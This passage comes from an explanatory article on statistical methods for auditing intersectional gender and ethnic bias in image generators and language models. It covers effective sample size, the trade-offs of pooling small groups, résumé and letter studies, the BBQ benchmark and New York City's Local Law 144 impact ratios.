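Even when every image has a new seed, outputs from one prompt are independent observations only for estimates about that prompt. Balestri's GPT Image results came from four prompts with 400 images each, and women made up 29.4% overall. As an estimate for those four prompts, this figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. As an estimate for neutral prompts in general, it rests on only four observations, and the margin is at least 48 points because the share of women was 0.8% for one prompt and 72.5% for another.

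The loss of information depends on how similar outputs from the same prompt are:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of images per prompt and ρ is the correlation between images from the same prompt. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,600 images from four prompts are equivalent to about 39 independent images, while 1,600 images from 160 prompts are equivalent to about 840. To support a general claim, an auditor should therefore use many prompts and bootstrap by resampling whole prompts instead of single images.

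The same issue arises with language models. *LLM GerryMandering* assumes that the residuals of different personas are independent, although its 10,000 personas share 50 scene descriptions. When the researchers adjusted for the scene, the same combinations still stood out.

### Can pooling erase the interaction?

The main objection to shrinkage is that it can remove the pattern an intersectional audit is meant to find. Pulling women's share among Black figures toward their overall share assumes that gender and ethnicity are probably unrelated. If women's true share is 20% among Black figures and 50% overall, estimates from five Black figures with k = 10 average 40%, which removes two-thirds of the gap. Shrinkage affects the smallest groups most because their estimates come mainly from other groups' data. This resembles the single-axis reasoning that Crenshaw criticized.

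Foulds and colleagues reply that their model allows "deviations justified by sufficient data," and Herlihy and colleagues include a separate coefficient for every cell for a similar reason. With enough figures, a real interaction reappears, as the 500-figure row in the smoothing table shows. Five figures could not have established it even without smoothing, because the raw interval runs from 0.5% to 72%.

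*LLM GerryMandering* provides some evidence for this reply. It planted large interactions in synthetic questionnaire data and tested MAIHDA, a hierarchical method from epidemiology that also pulls each cell's estimate toward the sum of its separate effects. MAIHDA detected 76% of the planted interactions, nearly as many as the paper's own method (78%), which does not pool. But every tested cell had at least 50 personas, so the result does not show that an interaction would still be detected after pooling in a cell of five. MAIHDA also flagged at least one false cell in 97% of the datasets without planted interactions, so pooling does not replace a correction for multiple tests.

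An auditor can limit the damage by publishing the raw counts beside the pooled estimate and testing for the interaction without pooling.

There is also little evidence on how these methods perform for generators. Foulds, Morina, Ferrara and their colleagues tested their methods only on classifiers, real-world outcome data and synthetic data, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* covers only classifiers for tabular data. Herlihy and colleagues used a classifier and speech-recognition systems. *LLM GerryMandering* studied language models, but it measured their ratings of personas rather than the people they generate.

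An auditor can narrow a confidence interval by running FLUX another 3,400 times, whereas a hospital cannot create more elderly Hispanic patients. Pooling is more useful when a model almost never depicts a group, when each output needs a human label, or when the audit combines so many attributes and prompts that some cells will always be small.

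## Gender gaps within ethnic groups in letters and résumé ratings

Language models also write about people and rate them. The user or the application file supplies the person's identity, so an auditor can fix the number of people in each cell and measure how the model treats them. For any numerical outcome, such as a score, the gender gap within ethnicity e is

gap(e) = mean for women of ethnicity e − mean for men of ethnicity e

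As with the attractiveness scores in the first section, the interaction is the difference between two such gaps. Suppose a model rates job applicants from 0 to 100:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| Black | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The average gender gap is zero, but the interaction is 10 − (−10) = 20 points. The average gap also depends on the mix of applicants. If 80% of both the women and the men were White, women would average 76 and men 70.

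A group can also have the lowest score without an interaction. If White men scored 80, White women 75, Black men 70 and Black women 65, Black women would score lowest, but the gender gap would be −5 in both ethnic groups.

### Agency in biographies, reviews and letters

*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) measures agentic and communal language in models' descriptions of people. Agentic language presents someone as assertive or in charge, and communal language presents someone as caring or helpful. Wan and Chang wrote 5,400 prompts for biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters, each stating a name, a race and a gender. They ran the prompts three times on GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, all now out of date.

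A classifier labeled every sentence agentic or communal, and a text's score is its percentage of agentic sentences minus its percentage of communal ones. The classifier labeled 91.7% of test sentences correctly, compared with 46.7% for a method that matches word lists. But the test sentences were mostly ChatGPT paraphrases written to sound agentic or communal, so real letters may be harder to classify. The classifier also has no neutral label for plain facts.

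ChatGPT's reviews of professors had these average scores:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −33.54 | −27.98 | −5.56 |
| Black | −38.51 | −36.10 | −2.41 |
| Hispanic | −33.71 | −22.95 | −10.76 |
| Asian | −31.93 | −24.39 | −7.54 |

Black women had the lowest score, but the gender gap was smallest among Black professors because Black men also scored low. The gap was more than four times as large among Hispanic professors.

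Women scored lower than men of the same ethnicity for every model and type of text. The pattern in the paper's title was less consistent. White men had the highest score in five of the nine combinations of model and text type, and Black women had the lowest in five. Hispanic women had the lowest in the other four, and the gender gap was largest among Hispanic people in seven. The published tables give no margins of error for these gaps.

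Wan and Chang conclude that intersectional bias is much higher than gender or racial bias. Their bias score is the variance of the group averages, computed over two genders, four races or all eight combinations. Like the joint divergences in the face audit, the variance over combinations can be high without any interaction. For ChatGPT's reviews, the eight averages in the table have a variance of 26.8 (dividing by eight), which splits into

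26.8 = 10.8 (gender) + 13.7 (race) + 2.3 (interaction)

The interaction is thus about 9% of the total. The same calculation gives at most 11% for any model and type of text.

Their test of a simple remedy shows why it matters to measure the gender gap within each ethnic group. When they added an instruction to avoid gender and racial bias in agency, the average gender gap in ChatGPT's biographies shrank slightly, from −8.49 to −7.29, and the variance over all eight groups fell from 66.3 to 45.9. An auditor who relied on either summary score would have recorded an improvement. But while the gap among White people shrank from −8.22 to −1.16, the gap among Black people grew from −3.38 to −18.68.

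Newer models may behave differently. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) used 30 pairs of prompts to test letters by ChatGPT-5.0 for applicants to surgical training. The study varied only the applicant's gender, so it cannot compare gender gaps between ethnic groups.

### Résumé scores from GPT-3.5

In résumé audits, researchers usually keep qualifications the same or randomize them, and vary the name. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions and gave each résumé a name that signaled a gender and a race.

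The table shows average scores relative to White men, after adjusting for the résumés' other features:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +0.223 | 0 | +0.223 |
| Black | +0.379 | −0.303 | +0.682 |

The interaction is 0.459 points (0.682 − 0.223). About two-thirds of it comes from Black men's low scores, and the rest comes from Black women scoring higher than White women.

Analyzing race alone nearly hides this pattern, because a 0.303-point disadvantage for Black men and a 0.156-point advantage for Black women average to a disadvantage of only 0.074 points. Combining everyone who is female or Black, whom An and colleagues call "minority" applicants, is even less informative. It gives a 0.099-point advantage, although one of the three groups combined, Black men, scored lower than White men.

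These differences are tiny on a 100-point scale, but they matter more near a cutoff. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get a job. Compared with White men, the probability of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for White women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. The gender gap in women's favor would be 1.4 percentage points among White applicants and 3.1 among Black applicants.

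The version that An, Huang and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covers five models, including GPT-4o. In *AI in hiring*, a VoxDev summary of that work, the researchers describe the same general pattern, with models favoring women and disadvantaging Black men.

### Why audits disagree about direction

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone screen, using about 6,000 real job postings and comparing applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5's invitation rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White applicants than for Black applicants, and 1.92 points higher for men than for women. The other models, released from 2024 on, favored Black applicants by up to 3.01 points or showed no significant racial gap. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias, ten favored women by up to 5.80 points and two showed no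 significant gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 reversed the bias. But GPT-3.5 is their only model from before 2024, so the comparison over time depends heavily on it. GPT-3.5 favored men in these yes-or-no decisions but women in An and colleagues' scores. Besides the task, the two studies differed in their prompts, résumés and possibly the version of the model, so the cause of this reversal is unclear.

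Gao and colleagues compared women with men of the same race, but their main gender results pool Black and White applicants. Claude 3 Haiku's 5.80-point preference for women could come from a gap of 5.80 points in both groups, or from 11.60 in one and none in the other. GPT-5.4-mini's gap of nearly zero could likewise be the average of opposite gaps, as in the four-number example. The researchers could calculate the gap within each group without running the models again.

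In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) tested 18 models on applications for credit, a job and an apartment. The prompts stated gender, race, age, citizenship and education instead of signaling identity through names. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times in each setting. White men without degrees had the lowest average rating in all three settings, and Black women with degrees had the highest.

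This result does not require an interaction either:

| Points out of 100 | Credit | Job | Apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Black over White | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.62 |
| Degree over no degree | 1.54 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| Sum of the three | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| Observed gap, highest to lowest group | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.56 |

Despite the close match, the gender gap could differ between Black and White applicants. The highest and lowest groups differ in all three attributes, and in a balanced design every interaction between two attributes cancels out of that comparison. Only an interaction among all three could make the sum differ from the observed gap. Chupilkin plots the averages for all eight groups, but the main tests of gender pool Black and White applicants.

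The job ratings are also close to the maximum of 100, with an average of 94.68 and 14% of ratings at exactly 100. If a model would otherwise rate Black women above 100, the limit would shrink the gender gap among Black applicants and create an apparent interaction between gender and ethnicity.

An older study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), found nearly the opposite pattern. It treated hiring as a search for the résumés that best match a job. According to HR Dive, the models favored White names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%, and never favored Black men's names over White men's. The last result compares men of different races, so it does not show how women fared relative to men of the same race.

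| Audit | Task | Gender | Race | Gender gap within each race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Matching résumés to jobs | Rarely favored women | Favored White names | Not in the figures above |
| An and colleagues | Scoring résumés | Favored women | Lower scores for Black men, higher for Black women | Follows from the published averages |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes-or-no decisions | GPT-3.5 favored men, most newer models women | GPT-3.5 favored White applicants, most newer models Black applicants | Pooled in the main results |
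| Chupilkin | Rating short profiles | Favored women | Favored Black applicants | Pooled in the main tests |

### Unequal treatment without an average gap

Names can affect scores even when the average gender gap is zero in every ethnic group. If changing a man's name to a woman's raised the scores of half the applicants in each group by two points and lowered the rest by two, every score would change but the average gap would still be zero.

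In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. They made eight versions of each résumé, with names typical of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian women and men. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. Average length and sentiment hardly differed between groups, but the wording of the fourth sentence sometimes changed sharply. In one example, Llama credited an applicant for chief executive with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and with "staff management" under a Black man's. A classifier scored the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1 for agency.

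GPT-4o-mini then rated each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. Average ratings differed significantly between the eight groups when it read the original résumés, but not when it read only the fourth sentence of summaries by the model Gemma. However, the share of résumés whose highest- and lowest-rated versions were at least two points apart rose from 5.4% with the original résumés to 14.0% with the summary sentences. An audit that compared only group averages would have rated the summary sentences as the better input, even though they made individual ratings less stable.

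Much of this instability occurs even when the name stays the same. Nghiem and colleagues ran every version twice. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name caused an unusually large shift in wording, rerunning the same name also caused one. Without the repeated runs, an auditor could mistake ordinary randomness for an effect of the name. The study's heat maps compare women and men of the same ethnicity, but they show how often large differences occur, not which gender benefits.

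### Repeated runs on the BBQ benchmark

In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) also repeated their prompts. They tested six models on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one question, a Black man and a White woman approach the narrator, and the model is asked who was trying to buy drugs. The correct answer is "unknown" unless an added sentence identifies the person.

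On race and gender questions that didn't give enough information to answer, five models were right at least 99% of the time, and Llama 3 was right 24% of the time. With enough information, accuracy ranged from 74% for Llama 3 to 93% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These results cannot measure gender gaps within ethnic groups because Boufaied and colleagues kept only the 5,232 questions in which the two people differ in both race and gender. That removed every comparison within a group, such as between a Black woman and a Black man. When a model chooses between a Black man and a White woman, its answer could reflect gender, race or their combination.

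The size-weighted deviation and differential fairness gave conflicting results, as they often do for small groups. The deviation on these questions was at most 0.02 for every model, but its maximum would be only 1/30, or about 0.03, if the benchmark's 30 combinations of ethnicity and gender were equally common. Differential fairness was infinite for five of the six models on questions with enough information.

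Boufaied and colleagues also report that five models were more accurate when the correct answer contradicted a stereotype. This finding is doubtful because those accuracy figures are identical to the stereotype scores in the next column of the published table for all six models, which suggests a copying error.

The repeated runs covered 448 questions, each asked 20 times, half about race and gender and half about race and socioeconomic status. Llama 3 gave its most common answer to a question 73% of the time on average, and the other models did so 97% to nearly 100% of the time. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged 99.5%, fell to 55% on at least one question.

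Boufaied and colleagues concluded from the repetitions that no model was both fair and fully consistent. The paper does not compare one run with 20 on the same questions, so it does not show how often a single run would have led to a different verdict. The count of stereotyped questions also depends on the number of runs, since one stereotyped error in 20 is enough to flag a question. A model that makes such an error 1% of the time would have an 18% chance of being flagged on each question.

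Claude Sonnet 4's results also varied with the wording of the questions. It had no flagged questions among those that implied something negative, such as theft. Among the other questions, 5 of 112 were flagged when the text lacked the information needed to answer, and 7 of 112 when the text supplied it. The paper's statement that the model made no stereotyped errors therefore applies only to the negative questions.

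### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires intersectional measurement for some hiring software. Employers that use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion must obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary.

The rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection define an impact ratio:

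impact ratio = category's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected category

For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the whole sample's median. The auditor must calculate the ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rules set no passing ratio, although the formula resembles the one used in the 80% rule.

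An and colleagues' results show what the combinations add. If all four groups were equally large and the employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, the ratios would be approximately:

| Category | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 36.1% | 1.00 |
| Men | 33.9% | 0.94 |
| White | 35.3% | 1.00 |
| Black | 34.7% | 0.98 |
| Black women | 36.3% | 1.00 |
| White women | 36.0% | 0.99 |
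| White men | 34.6% | 0.95 |
| Black men | 33.2% | 0.91 |

The race ratio of 0.98 barely reflects the lower rate for Black men. The rules do not require a gender comparison within each ethnic group, but a reader can calculate it by dividing one ratio by another. Men's selection rate is 91% of women's among Black applicants and 96% among White applicants.

Audits that report results only by single attributes do not show the gender gap within each ethnic group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites a study of about 400,000 candidates on a commercial hiring platform, conducted by researchers affiliated with the platform. The study found ratios of 0.93 for Black relative to White candidates and 0.98 for women relative to men, but these figures do not determine the ratio for Black women.

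An impact ratio near 1 also does not measure whether a tool works. Webster tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A tool that selected applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample.

### The 2% exclusion

If an auditor excludes a category from the impact ratios because it makes up less than 2% of the data, they must explain why and still publish the number of people in it and their selection or scoring rate. Readers can therefore calculate the missing ratio, but anyone who reads only the published ratios will not see it.

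The exclusion keeps unreliable estimates out of the audit. In a set of 1,000 applicants, a category just under the limit has 19 people. If their selection rate were 35%, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points. A tiny category can also distort the other categories' impact ratios, because the highest selection rate is the denominator. If four of five people in one category were selected, a category with a 35% selection rate would have an impact ratio of 0.44.

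But a category's percentage of the data is a poor guide to how reliable its results are. In a set of 400,000 applicants, a category with 1.9% of the data has 7,600 people, and the margin of error for the same selection rate is about 1 point. The auditor could still exclude that category. Combining data from several employers, which the rules allow under certain conditions, would add people to the category but might not raise its percentage.

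The exclusion also affects combinations more than single attributes. An ethnic group that makes up 3% of applicants stays in the ratios for race and ethnicity. But if half of its members are women, its women and men each make up only 1.5%, and the auditor can exclude both. The published ratios would show how the group fared overall but not whether the tool treated its women and men differently. A minimum number of people per category would avoid this problem in large audits and still exclude unreliable ratios in small ones.
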